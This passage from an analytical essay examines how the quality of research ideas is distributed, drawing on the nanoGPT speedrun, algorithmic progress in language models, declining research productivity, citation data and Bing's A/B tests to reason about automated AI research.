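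A large gain doesn't require a deep idea either. METR used Anthropic's Claude Code to help classify each record by how original it was. Shallow and moderate ideas together gave a 21-fold speed-up out of the total 31-fold, or 89% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Record 12, for example, came mainly from adopting FlexAttention, newly released software written by others. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the competition only a factor of 1.6. Contestants spent much of the early period catching up with published research, so the speed-ups mostly reflect the value of known ideas for this task. Among the records after the first 20, a third of the ideas were new.

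This looks encouraging for automated research, because an AI system limited to fairly shallow ideas could in principle have achieved most of the speed-up, though it may have needed people to find the deeper ideas first. Two of the large early records, for example, would have been impossible without Muon.

METR identified four records that contestants had set with AI agents, each with a human co-contributor. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, put the time savings from two of them at about 1.2% and 0.9%, or 0.35% and 0.26% of the total logarithmic gain. These savings are close to the 1.3% average for records in the later period, though far smaller than Muon's 21% cut. METR concluded that the AI-assisted records were not particularly different from recent human ones, and that four were too few to show whether agents have shallower ideas.

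Gains have remained small since then. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a blog post by a contestant working with two Yale classmates, describes a cut in training time from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds, or 0.7%, in May 2026. The three tried a couple of dozen ideas, most of which made training worse. The one that worked removes redundant information from the output of the model's attention layers and lets the model learn how much to remove. A version that removed a fixed amount had narrowly failed. The learned version allowed 30 fewer training steps but made each step slower, which cancelled about two-thirds of the time saved.

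The post suggests that gains have shrunk partly because anything that replaces part of the existing method must beat a component that experts have tuned for months, whereas an addition only has to be better than nothing. The experiments support this to some extent. When the contestants let the model adjust a setting called attention temperature, training returned it to almost exactly the value it already had.

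Failed attempts like these don't appear in the ledger. If contestants tried 20 ideas for every record, the five largest improvements would be about 0.3% of all ideas tried, instead of 7% of the successful ones, and would still account for 47% of the gain. The ledger also omits very small successes, because a change to the training method must pass a statistical test to count.

An advance's share of the speedrun's gains also doesn't measure its value elsewhere. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Jordan doubts that the limit on output scores, which gave record 18 its 1.4%, would work at larger scales. Muon may therefore have been worth far more than five times as much as that record, and the speedrun shares would understate the inequality between them. Many of the gains do seem to carry over to somewhat larger models.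 Jordan applied the methods from October 2024 to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times as large as the speedrun's, and matched the performance of a standard version for $233 instead of $576.

### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined which advances were responsible for that estimated gain and how an advance's value changes with the size of the training run.

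They measured each advance by its *compute-equivalent gain*. If a new method needs only C/f units of computing power to match what an old method achieves with C, its gain is f. They then removed or replaced parts of a small modern language model one at a time, including its optimiser and its way of encoding word positions, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to perform as well. Most changes had a gain of less than 2, and a handful accounted for most of the total gain.

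The changes they tested produced a much smaller gain together than their separate gains suggest. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7 over a *long short-term memory network* (LSTM), the standard kind of model before the Transformer, but the actual combined gain was 7.9. Some of the changes evidently solve the same problem, so a forecaster who multiplies gains from separate papers will overestimate progress.

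Even with generous allowances for changes Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, such as better data, the total for small training runs was below 100, far short of 22,000. They attribute most of the difference to a few advances that become more valuable in larger runs.

The argument starts from how a model's error falls as computing power C increases. Leaving aside the error that no model can remove:

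1. Suppose an LSTM's error falls as a · C^(−p) and a Transformer's falls as b · C^(−q), with q larger than p.
2. Let C′ be the computing power with which the Transformer matches an LSTM trained with C. Then b · C′^(−q) = a · C^(−p).
3. Solving for C′ shows that it is proportional to C^(p/q).
4. The gain, C/C′, is therefore proportional to C^(1 − p/q), which keeps rising with C.

If p is 10% smaller than q, the gain grows as C^0.1, so a millionfold increase in computing power makes it four times as large. If p and q are equal, the gain is the same at every scale.

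In their experiments, the Transformer's error fell faster with scale than the LSTM's, so its gain over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a low standard of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. They also compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked several improvements made since 2017. The error of both fell at nearly the same rate, so those improvements gave about the same gain at every scale tested.

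If the curves are extended to a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 calculations, the size that the trend among notable models gives for 2023, the total gain is about 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, or 72% of the logarithmic gain. Another 16% comes from the "Chinchilla" rule, a 2022 finding that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text. Everything else accounts for a factor of 2.6, or 12%. The gain is far more concentrated than in the speedrun, where no record accounted for more than 11.1%.

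If these estimates are right, Hanson's claim that most value comes from many small innovations fails for large-scale language models, at least over this period. His conclusion about rival teams may still hold. Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017 and competitors adopted it, so the largest advance in the data did not leave one team permanently ahead. The Transformer also combined several existing techniques, including attention and shortcut connections, which fits his point that big ideas depend on smaller ones. But an advance whose value grows with scale helps whoever has the most computing power more, even when everyone knows about it.

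The 72% figure is much less certain than the experimental results. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained for these comparisons had 29 million parameters, and their estimates for 2023 extend the curves to training runs many thousands of times larger. Over that range, a small error in p or q becomes a large error in the gain. The two largest advances still accounted for most of the logarithmic gain when the researchers changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction. However, they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better, and researchers have spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers. Ho's estimate is also 6.5 times their total. Better data or many small advances could account for the gap, which would make progress less concentrated. But another researcher has argued that Ho's estimate is about ten times too high.

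*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, an analysis of the speedrun by one of the paper's authors, found no advance in it that clearly becomes more valuable with scale. This is roughly what one would expect from a competition that fixes model size, because contestants have nothing to gain by submitting ideas that help only in much larger models.

Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use *mixture of experts*, a design that activates only part of the model for each word. They estimate that this design doubles efficiency at every scale, so the series shows no progress after the first model when compared with ordinary Transformers of the same size. Compared with LSTMs, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year without any new invention, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with model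 size. A forecaster who attributes that growth to a steady flow of new ideas, and assumes that AI will multiply them, will overestimate how much the extra ideas will add.

The dependence on scale also makes the best ideas hard to recognise. An automated laboratory can run many more tests if it uses small models, but those tests may be worst at predicting the eventual value of the ideas that matter most. In the smallest comparisons, the Transformer looked like a useful improvement but not like the source of most later progress. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some valuable algorithms even make small models worse. A laboratory that keeps only what helps small models would discard such an algorithm, however many ideas it tried.

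## What happened when research effort grew

Many fields have multiplied their research effort over the past century, and their histories provide rough evidence of what more ideas achieve. The fields that expanded were not chosen at random, and researchers tend to try the easiest ideas first, whereas the search models assume that good and bad ideas arrive in random order. But few other data cover a whole field whose research effort grew ten- or twentyfold.

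### Eighteen times as many researchers

For decades from the early 1970s, chipmakers doubled the density of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pace known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that a doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. (Their co-author is the same Jones who modelled ideas as recipes.)

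"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of college graduates. It defines research productivity as the percentage improvement per researcher, so a field that improves at the same pace with 18 times as many researchers has lost about 94% of its research productivity.

Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, notes that research effort on corn and soybeans rose more than 20-fold if only breeding and genetic engineering count, or sixfold if pesticides and fertilisers count too, but yields grew no faster. Research on cotton and wheat stayed roughly constant for long periods. Yet Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) reports that the yields of all four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015.

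The extra effort on corn and soybeans evidently didn't put them far ahead of the other two crops. Comparing the four is better evidence than any single series, because all of them had access to the same general advances in farming. But it isn't a clean experiment, because companies may have spent more on corn after its easy gains had run out, and a breeding method developed for one crop can help another.

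### What the decline implies about the tail

Falling research productivity is not in itself evidence of a thin tail. Kortum's model, with its Pareto tail, predicts a fall too:

1. Let A be the quality of the best idea, S the number of ideas tried each year and K the number tried so far. Leaving out luck, A grows in proportion to K^(1/alpha).
2. K grows at the rate S/K, so A grows at the rate S/(alpha · K).
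3. Research productivity is this growth rate divided by S, or 1/(alpha · K). It falls as fast as K rises, whatever alpha is.
4. Since K is proportional to A^alpha, research productivity is proportional to A^(−alpha). Each 1% improvement in A therefore lowers it by alpha percent.

The last step offers a way to measure alpha. Bloom and colleagues report how much research productivity fell in each field for every 1% of improvement, which is alpha if Kortum's model is right. The table uses a cautious version of their estimates. It assumes that pay for equally able graduates rose 1% a year faster than average graduate pay, in case the average graduate became less able as more people went to college. The last column gives 10^(1/alpha).

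| Field and period | Yearly change in research productivity | Implied alpha | Gain in the best from ten times as many ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 100,000 times |
| Semiconductor industry productivity, 1975–2011 | −4.6% | 0.3 | 2,200 times |
| US farm productivity, 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 4.2 times |
| Productivity of the whole US economy, 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 2.5 times |
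| Corn yields, including crop protection research, 1969–2009 | −5.2% | 3.8 | 1.8 times |
| Corn yields, seed research only, 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 | 1.4 times |

Research productivity fell at broadly similar rates in chips and corn, but chips improved so much faster that the implied exponents differ by a factor of 20 or more. A forecaster can't sensibly apply one field's alpha to another.

The alpha of 0.2 for chips is hard to believe as a description of single ideas, because it implies a distribution so unequal that its average is infinite. More likely, the model doesn't fit chips. Engineers combine advances in optics, materials and circuit design instead of choosing the one best idea. The gains from these advances multiply, so many modest improvements can produce the growth that the model attributes to a few enormous ones.

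The corn figures are more plausible, but several distributions with different tails could produce them. With a lognormal distribution of sigma 1, a field that has tried 1,000 ideas improves as if alpha were 3.4, and one that has tried a million improves as if alpha were 5.0. With an exponential distribution, the apparent alpha is ln K, where K is the number of ideas tried, so it is 6.9 after 1,000 ideas. Both corn estimates are close to values in this range.

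For the whole economy, an alpha of 2.5 looks much more encouraging than the values above 10 that Kortum drew from earlier statistical studies. They differ largely because those studies attributed only a small part of productivity growth to industrial research, while Bloom and colleagues compare research with all of that growth. If better management or education produced some of it, the true alpha is higher than 2.5.

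In one series in the appendix, research productivity in cotton rose by 2.3% a year when crop protection is included, a rise that no tail exponent can produce. Harvests also depend on weather, pests and farmers' choices, so yields are a noisy measure of ideas. For the semiconductor industry, Bloom and colleagues allow five years for research to take effect. If the delay is longer and spending is growing, they compare today's gains with too large a research effort, which makes research look less productive than it was. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, the agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) challenge the claim that falling research productivity caused the slowdown in American productivity growth after the Second World War.

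### Counting the ideas that beat the frontier

Jones proposed counting improvements as a more direct test. Kortum's model implies a constant number of records a year. In the recipe model, each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes and so adds about 0.7 (ln 2) records per product, however many ingredients came before. If each researcher evaluates a fixed number of ingredients a year, the number of records a year grows in proportion to the number of researchers.

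Patents are a natural measure of records, because a patent is meant to improve on what exists. Kortum's prediction looked right when he made it, because US inventors had received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, while research effort grew many times over.

The pattern then ended as the number of patents rose. In 2019, the US patent office granted 186,000 patents to US inventors and about 204,000 to foreign inventors. Jones considers the combined total more relevant, because a country benefits from the ideas it uses, wherever they were invented. He calculates that in Kortum's model the rise in patents would have made the economy grow eight times as fast, but no such acceleration occurred.

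Changes in patent law could explain some of the rise, because a patent in 2020 may represent a smaller advance than one in 1980. Jones therefore also used a count of *breakthrough patents*, which Kelly and colleagues identified as patents whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Such patents should have been worth filing both before and after the legal changes.

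The number of breakthroughs rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980 and more than 20-fold over the century. It climbed until the end of the 1930s, collapsed during the Second World War, stayed fairly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002. Computers and electronics account for much of the growth since 1950, but the number of breakthroughs in all other fields still grew by 2.0% a year between 1950 and 2002.

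Two other series show a similar trend. Between 1950 and 1990, mostly before the legal changes, patenting fell in only 8 of 129 technology classes, including leather, railways and textile treatments. Academic publications have grown by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970, depending on the database.

Jones concludes that the evidence favours thin tails and many combinations, but cautions that economists have no solid measure of innovation. He acknowledges that the breakthrough series is hard to reconcile with income per person, which grew at a stable rate through the 20th century, both in decades when breakthroughs were flat and in decades when they rose sharply. He suggests that long and variable delays and measurement problems must account for this. Accounts of recent decades also differ. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* describes breakthrough patents as well below their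 peak, while the growth rates Jones gives stop at 2002.

A growing range of products would reconcile the patent counts with Pareto tails more simply. Kortum assumed a fixed range. If the range grows by 3% a year and each product yields a constant number of records a year, total patents also grow by 3% a year, although no product improves any faster. The growth in patents within so many technology classes counts only partly against this explanation, because a class such as electric components covers far more products than it once did.

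The size of each improvement would be better evidence than the number of improvements, since each new record should beat the last by the same average percentage under a Pareto tail but by a shrinking percentage under an exponential one. The improvements shrank in the nanoGPT speedrun, but that is one small contest whose entrants began by catching up with published research. Patent counts can't distinguish the two tails without a consistent measure of how much each patent improved on the last.

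### Large fields and familiar papers

Search models assume that a field recognises its best idea as soon as someone tests it, but a field that publishes 100,000 papers a year may not.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. Citations were more concentrated when fields were larger. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of the field's citations when it published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changed more slowly in large fields, and a new paper was less likely ever to join it.

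Having more existing papers to beat doesn't quite explain why the most-cited lists of large fields turn over more slowly. In a field that grows by 5% a year, this year's papers are about 5% of all papers published so far, whether the field is large or small. If papers were independent draws and citations followed quality, new papers would therefore take about 5% of the places on the list each year. Size matters in this calculation only if large fields also grow more slowly, which some mature ones do.

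Chu and Evans instead suggest that readers who face too many papers fall back on well-known ones, and that new ideas compete so fiercely for attention that none gathers a following. If so, the extra papers may include excellent ideas that nobody notices. Their data are consistent with this explanation, but citations can't show whether the overlooked papers were any good. Bhattacharya and Packalen also link stagnation in science to declining attention to new ideas. They propose that universities and funders measure novelty as well as impact, to give scientists more reason to take on risky projects.

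### Attention in computer science

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for such effects in AI's own field. They collected 7.2 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract. For each year, they measured inequality in keyword use with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate.

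The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Citation inequality rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 over the same period. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55%. Researchers changed subfield nearly 919,000 times, and 54% of those moves were into AI.

These figures are relevant to how many independent draws a growing field makes, because ten thousand variants of one design count as far fewer draws than ten thousand separate ideas. The keyword data suggest some movement towards such variants. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.26 to 0.33, though that is still far from everyone working on the same thing. Concentration may also be sensible for a while, if the popular design is where the good ideas are.

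Lu and colleagues go further and claim that each breakthrough uses up the variety the next one needs. To test this, they treated each noun as an idea. A noun counted as stable once it appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without being stable. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that began the deep learning boom, and again after the Transformer. It declined after each jump. They also fitted an S-shaped growth curve to the number of living nouns in each period. The number eventually fell slightly below the fitted ceiling after AlexNet and far below it after the Transformer.

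This part of the evidence is weak. The fitted curve has six adjustable numbers, and the AlexNet period, 2012 to 2017, provides at most six yearly counts. A curve that flexible will fit almost any short series. Nouns are also a poor measure of ideas, because a breakthrough often gives an old word a new meaning. "Transformer" and "attention" were ordinary nouns in computer science before 2017. The researchers got similar results with noun phrases, which reduces this problem but does not solve it. They accept that the years since 2022 are too few for a firm conclusion about large language models.

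Three breakthroughs are too few to show what the field would have done without them. The researchers repeated the analysis in structural biology and found a more mixed picture. New ideas rose and fell after improvements in cryo-electron microscopy, a method of imaging molecules, and again more weakly after AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. But the number of living ideas grew strongly after AlphaFold, so a breakthrough can evidently restore variety as well as reduce it. The researchers think AlphaFold revived nearly dormant work on proteins whose structures had resisted other methods.

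The preprint also simulates a policy, adopted by several AI conferences, that requires authors who submit more papers to review more. Five of the 100 simulated scientists submit ten times as many papers as the others. Under this policy, those five do much of the reviewing, and accepted papers cluster around their tastes. The result depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers care far more about their own taste than about quality, and Lu and colleagues present it only as an illustration of what could happen.

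### The dispute over disruptiveness

Another measure tries to separate papers that replace earlier work from papers that extend it. The *CD index* considers all later papers that cite a given paper or anything in its reference list:

CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. A score near 1 means that later papers cite the paper without its references, and a score near −1 means that they cite the two together.

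Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, calculated the index for about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field, but the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant. If the index is valid, many more papers produced about the same number of important breaks with the past. This is closer to Kortum's constant flow of records than to the rising flow that Jones reports using a different way of counting breakthroughs.

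Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science*, argue that the decline comes from faulty records. If the database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such entries were more common among older papers. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents and found that most did have references, which the database had missed.

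Suppose papers with recorded references always average 0.02, while the share of cited papers without recorded references falls from 30% to 5%. The overall average then falls 78%, from 0.31 to 0.07, even though science hasn't changed. Holst and colleagues also showed that randomly rearranged citations reproduce the reported decline, as long as the papers without references stay in the data.

Park and colleagues have replied that a decline remains after they adjust for these papers. Even if they are right, the original figure of more than 90% is not a safe estimate of the size of the decline. Forecasters should not use it as evidence that returns to research have collapsed.

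### More compounds, fewer drugs

Pharmaceutical research comes closest to what many people expect of automated research, because trying an idea became much cheaper. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues, 2012) reports that new methods raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year about 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. The cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell about tenfold after the mid-1990s.

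The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a total fall of around 80-fold. Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, spelling the "Moore" in Moore's law backwards.

Bloom and colleagues started from a later year, adjusted for costs differently, and found a smaller decline. Drug companies' research effort rose ninefold after 1970, while approvals per unit of effort fell 11-fold by 2007.

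Scannell and colleagues discuss several causes. Regulators became more cautious, companies spent too freely, and new drugs had to outperform a growing stock of good old ones, many of them cheap because their patents had expired. The last cause matches the search model, in which a new draw is less likely to set a record as earlier draws accumulate. Akcigit and Liu, whose work Bloom and colleagues cite, suggest that companies increasingly repeat each other's dead ends, which would mean there are fewer independent draws than projects.

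The remaining cause, and the most relevant to automated research, is that companies came to rely on testing huge numbers of compounds against isolated proteins. Success in such a test may be weak evidence that a drug helps patients.

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) define *predictive validity* as the correlation between a test's results and what happens in patients. They calculate that raising this correlation by 0.1 can be worth as much as screening 10 or even 100 times as many drug candidates.

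A simplified version of their model shows why. It assumes that test scores and true merit, both measured in standard deviations from the average, are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ. A company screens N compounds and develops the one with the best score. That compound's expected merit is ρ times the expected best score. The expected best score is 3.24 for 1,000 compounds and 3.85 for 10,000.

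| Predictive validity (ρ) | Merit with 1,000 compounds | Merit with 10,000 | Merit with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 |

A company whose test has a ρ of 0.5 can gain as much by raising it to 0.6 as by screening ten times as many compounds. Improving ρ from 0.3 to 0.4 is worth nearly as much as screening 100 times as many. This is because the best score rises slowly with the number of compounds screened, while the merit of the chosen compound rises in direct proportion to ρ.

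The result doesn't depend on drug value having a thin tail. If value is lognormal with sigma 1, either raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 or screening 10,000 compounds instead of 1,000 still increases the expected value by about a third.

The same table can explain stagnation. A company that replaces a slow test with a predictive validity of 0.6 with a cheap one at 0.5, and screens ten times as many compounds for the same money, does no better than before. Scannell and Bosley argue that something like this happened across the industry. Good tests led to effective drugs for the diseases they represented well, such as high blood pressure. Research then shifted to diseases with poor tests, such as Alzheimer's. This explanation fits the history but is hard to confirm, because companies rarely know the predictive validity of their tests. They give patients only a few of the compounds they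 screen, and never learn how the rejected ones would have done.

A laboratory that tries out training methods on small AI models instead of large ones faces the same trade-off.

The decline in drug research productivity has since stopped. According to Bloom and colleagues, approvals per unit of effort fell 11-fold, then partly recovered, so that by 2014 they were down fivefold. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) dates the turn to about 2010 and attributes much of it to better information for choosing what to develop, including genetic evidence linking proteins to diseases. That fits the emphasis on predictive validity, though companies also moved towards rare diseases, where trials can be smaller and competition is weaker. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 59 new drugs in 2018 and 50 in 2024, roughly twice the typical number in the 2000s.

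The number of approvals is also a crude measure of success because new drugs differ so much in value. Only two or three of the new drugs approved in a typical year become commercial successes, and Works in Progress reports that fewer blockbusters are reaching the market. Approvals could double with little change in the total value of new drugs if the additional drugs are mostly worth little.

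## Controlled experiments on many ideas at once

Historical records omit most failed ideas and rarely measure the successful ones in a common unit. Data from internet companies avoid both problems. These companies test thousands of product changes in *A/B tests*, which show the new version to some randomly chosen users and the old version to others. Each test measures a change's effect, good or bad, on the same few indicators. The tests give an unusually direct view of how the quality of ideas varies, although changes to a website are not scientific discoveries.

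### The ideas tested at Bing

In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) analysed experiments on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They discarded many tests with unreliable data, leaving 1,505 experiments on search ranking and the user interface, then removed some with engineering or design problems, leaving 1,466. The average test included about 19 million users and lasted 11 days. Their main indicator was the *success rate*, the proportion of searches in which users found what they were looking for.

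Most changes had almost no effect. The measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the middle half spanned only 0.036%, compared with about 0.085% in a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The best result was a 1.525% improvement, 24 standard deviations above the average, and that one test accounts for about 40% of the variance in all 1,466 results. Even small improvements are valuable, because people at Bing consider a 1% rise in the success rate worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

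Each measured effect combines a true effect with random error. To separate them, Azevedo and colleagues assumed that true effects follow a *Student t-distribution*, a bell-shaped curve with a power-law tail on each side. Its "degrees of freedom" equal the tail exponent alpha. They then chose the curve that made the observed results most probable, given each test's standard error (the typical size of its random error).

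The table shows their estimates for the success rate and five other indicators. The last column gives 10^(1/alpha), the factor by which the best idea improves with ten times as many draws.

| Indicator | Spread of measured effects | Average standard error | Alpha | Gain in the best from ten times as many ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.063% | 0.029% | 1.15 | 7.4 times |
| Short-run indicator 1 | 0.045% | 0.025% | 1.22 | 6.6 times |
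| Short-run indicator 2 | 0.596% | 0.103% | 0.84 | 16 times |
| Short-run indicator 3 | 0.078% | 0.044% | 1.32 | 5.7 times |
| Long-run indicator 1 | 0.158% | 0.158% | 4.0 | 1.8 times |
| Long-run indicator 2 | 0.083% | 0.092% | 3.8 | 1.8 times |

The short-run tails are much heavier than the tail of citations, but the long-run tails are much thinner. Bing's engineers consider the long-run indicators, which measure how much people use the search engine over time, more important. They base most decisions on short-run indicators only because long-run effects are so hard to detect. If the long-run estimates are right, ideas with very large short-run gains add much less to long-run use than their short-run results suggest. But those estimates are weak evidence, because the measured long-run effects vary no more than they would from random error alone.

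The t-distribution used for these estimates also has the same exponent for large improvements and large failures. For short-run indicator 2, the largest fall was 13% and the largest rise was 5.9%, so part of the evidence for a heavy tail comes from large failures.

Later work by the same team gives similar results. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses an alpha of 1.31 for Bing. At that alpha, testing ten times as many ideas would make the best one 5.8 times as good. A draft of the Bing study, whose final version is *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, also reported that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains, according to *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter that quotes the study. A Pareto distribution would need an alpha of about 1.08 to concentrate value that much.

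A power law this heavy cannot continue far beyond the data. On the 2019 curve, about one idea in 10,000 would beat the 1.525% improvement. One in a million would raise the success rate by more than half, and one in ten million would roughly quadruple it, which is impossible if more than a quarter of searches already succeed.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

The Bing study examines how best to divide a limited number of users among tests of many ideas. Larger tests measure effects more precisely but leave fewer users for testing other ideas.

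In its model, the true effects of ideas are independent draws from a distribution called the *prior*, which represents what the company expects before testing. A test on n users has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ measures how much users vary. After the tests, the company launches every idea whose expected effect is positive, and the total gain is the sum of their effects. The average idea is slightly harmful, so untested ideas are not worth launching.

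If the prior has a thin tail, a very small test is almost useless, because its result is too noisy to outweigh the expectation that the idea does harm. If the tail is heavy enough, a small test can still find the rare enormous improvements, which hold most of the value. Azevedo and colleagues give a short argument for where the dividing line falls:

1. Suppose the company launches an idea only if its measured effect is at least five standard errors above zero. It will then almost certainly catch every idea whose true effect is more than seven standard errors, or t = 7σ/√n.
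2. With a Pareto tail, the share of ideas above t is proportional to t^(−alpha), and their average effect is proportional to t. The value found per idea tested is therefore proportional to t^(1 − alpha).
3. Since t is proportional to n^(−1/2), this value is proportional to n^((alpha − 1)/2).
4. If a company divides N users equally among I ideas, then n = N/I. Multiplying the value per idea by I gives a total proportional to N^((alpha − 1)/2) · I^((3 − alpha)/2).

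When alpha is below 3, the tails are heavier and the exponent on I is positive, so it is better to test more ideas on fewer users each. When alpha is above 3, the exponent is negative, and it is better to test fewer ideas more thoroughly. The researchers state the condition that alpha is below 3 as an infinite third moment, meaning that the average of the cubed effects is infinite. Their full proof adds a correction that changes slowly with n but doesn't change the threshold of 3.

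Testing ten times as many ideas on the same total number of users would raise the total gain 3.2-fold at an alpha of 2, and 8.4-fold at the 1.15 estimated for Bing's success rate. At 1.15, the same formula implies that 10% more users would add only about 0.7% to the total gain, and the researchers' detailed calculation gives almost the same figure.

That calculation suggests that Bing's tests were much larger than they needed to be. A test on 1 million users would capture 75% of the value of one on 20 million. Bing could therefore test 20 times as many ideas on the same users and gain about 15 times as much, as long as the additional ideas were as good as the existing ones. The researchers estimated that testing only 20% more ideas would raise total gains by 18.5%. The later draft quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing* gives 17.05%.

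The dividing line at 3 strictly applies only to very small tests. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, derive an exact formula for the value of a test when the prior is normal. With a normal prior that matches the spread of Bing's effects, a test on 1 million users captures about 20% of the value of one on 20 million. Testing 20 ideas on 1 million users each would then yield nearly four times as much value as testing one idea on all 20 million. Smaller tests would help Bing even if the tail were thin, but far less than the heavy tail implies.

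*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) keeps the main conclusion that the best strategy depends on whether most gains come from typical ideas or from rare large successes. If a company's gains come mostly from rare large successes, an AI system that supplied more ideas of the same quality would be very valuable to it, even if the company had no more users to test them on. Someone would still have to build each change before users could try it. The model assigns no cost to that work, but according to the newsletter's extract, testing more ideas would be profitable even if each experiment cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

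### Discounting a surprising result

The tail also determines how much of a measured improvement the company should believe. Ideas that do well in a test tend to be both good and lucky, so on average their measured effects overstate their true effects. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), from Amazon, warns that adding up the measured effects of launched features can greatly overstate what a team has achieved. Bayesian estimates, which combine each result with the prior, avoid this bias if the prior is right.

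The 2019 overview compares Bing's heavy-tailed prior with a normal prior that has about the same spread as the data. The table applies both to a typical test on 20 million users, with a standard error of 0.0224%.

| Measured improvement | Best estimate with the heavy-tailed prior | Best estimate with the normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.054% (2.4 standard errors) | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 0.081% (3.6 standard errors) | 0.05% | 0.03% |
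| 0.150% (6.7 standard errors) | 0.14% | 0.06% |

With the normal prior, the company should discount every large improvement by about 60%. With the heavy-tailed prior, it should discount the smallest improvement in the table by about 80% and the largest by only about 5%. Typical ideas do very little, so a moderately good result is probably luck, but a result many standard errors from zero is more likely to come from an exceptional idea than from luck.

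Tweedie's formula shows why. The best estimate equals the measured effect plus the squared standard error times the slope of the logarithm of the density of measured effects. For a normal distribution, that slope steepens in proportion to the distance from the centre, so the discount stays a fixed percentage of that distance. Far out in a power-law tail, the slope is about −(alpha + 1)/x, where x is the measured effect, so the discount shrinks as x grows.

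The decision to launch an idea also depends on the cost of launching it. If launching costs nothing, Bing should launch anything measured at least 0.47 standard errors above zero, far below the usual standard for statistical significance. If launching costs as much as a 0.01% improvement is worth, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors. Multiplying that cost by five raises the threshold only to 3.61, because Bing can take very good results nearly at face value.

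How far a positive result can be trusted also depends on the proportion of ideas that work. Kohavi's *seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters* calculates that a statistically significant improvement is real 89% of the time if a third of ideas work, but only 3.1% of the time if one in 500 does. This assumes a test that detects 80% of real improvements and wrongly flags 5% of the other ideas. If one idea in ten works, 64% of the significant improvements from the same test are real. An AI system that produces many more ideas but a lower proportion of good ones therefore makes each apparent success less trustworthy, unless the tests become stricter.

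### Outliers that come from faulty tests

A few faulty tests can make a thin-tailed distribution look heavy-tailed. Azevedo and colleagues describe a test that sends some users straight to the old page but redirects others to the new one. The redirect makes the new page load more slowly, so the page looks worse than it is. In other tests, a change makes the software better at detecting clicks, so users appear more active even if the change annoys them.

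Bots also cause errors. Dmitriev (2016) reported that they made up more than half of Bing's traffic and recommended A/A tests, in which both groups see the same version. If A/A tests show differences much more often than chance would produce, something is wrong with the system. He also quoted Twyman's law, which holds that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong.

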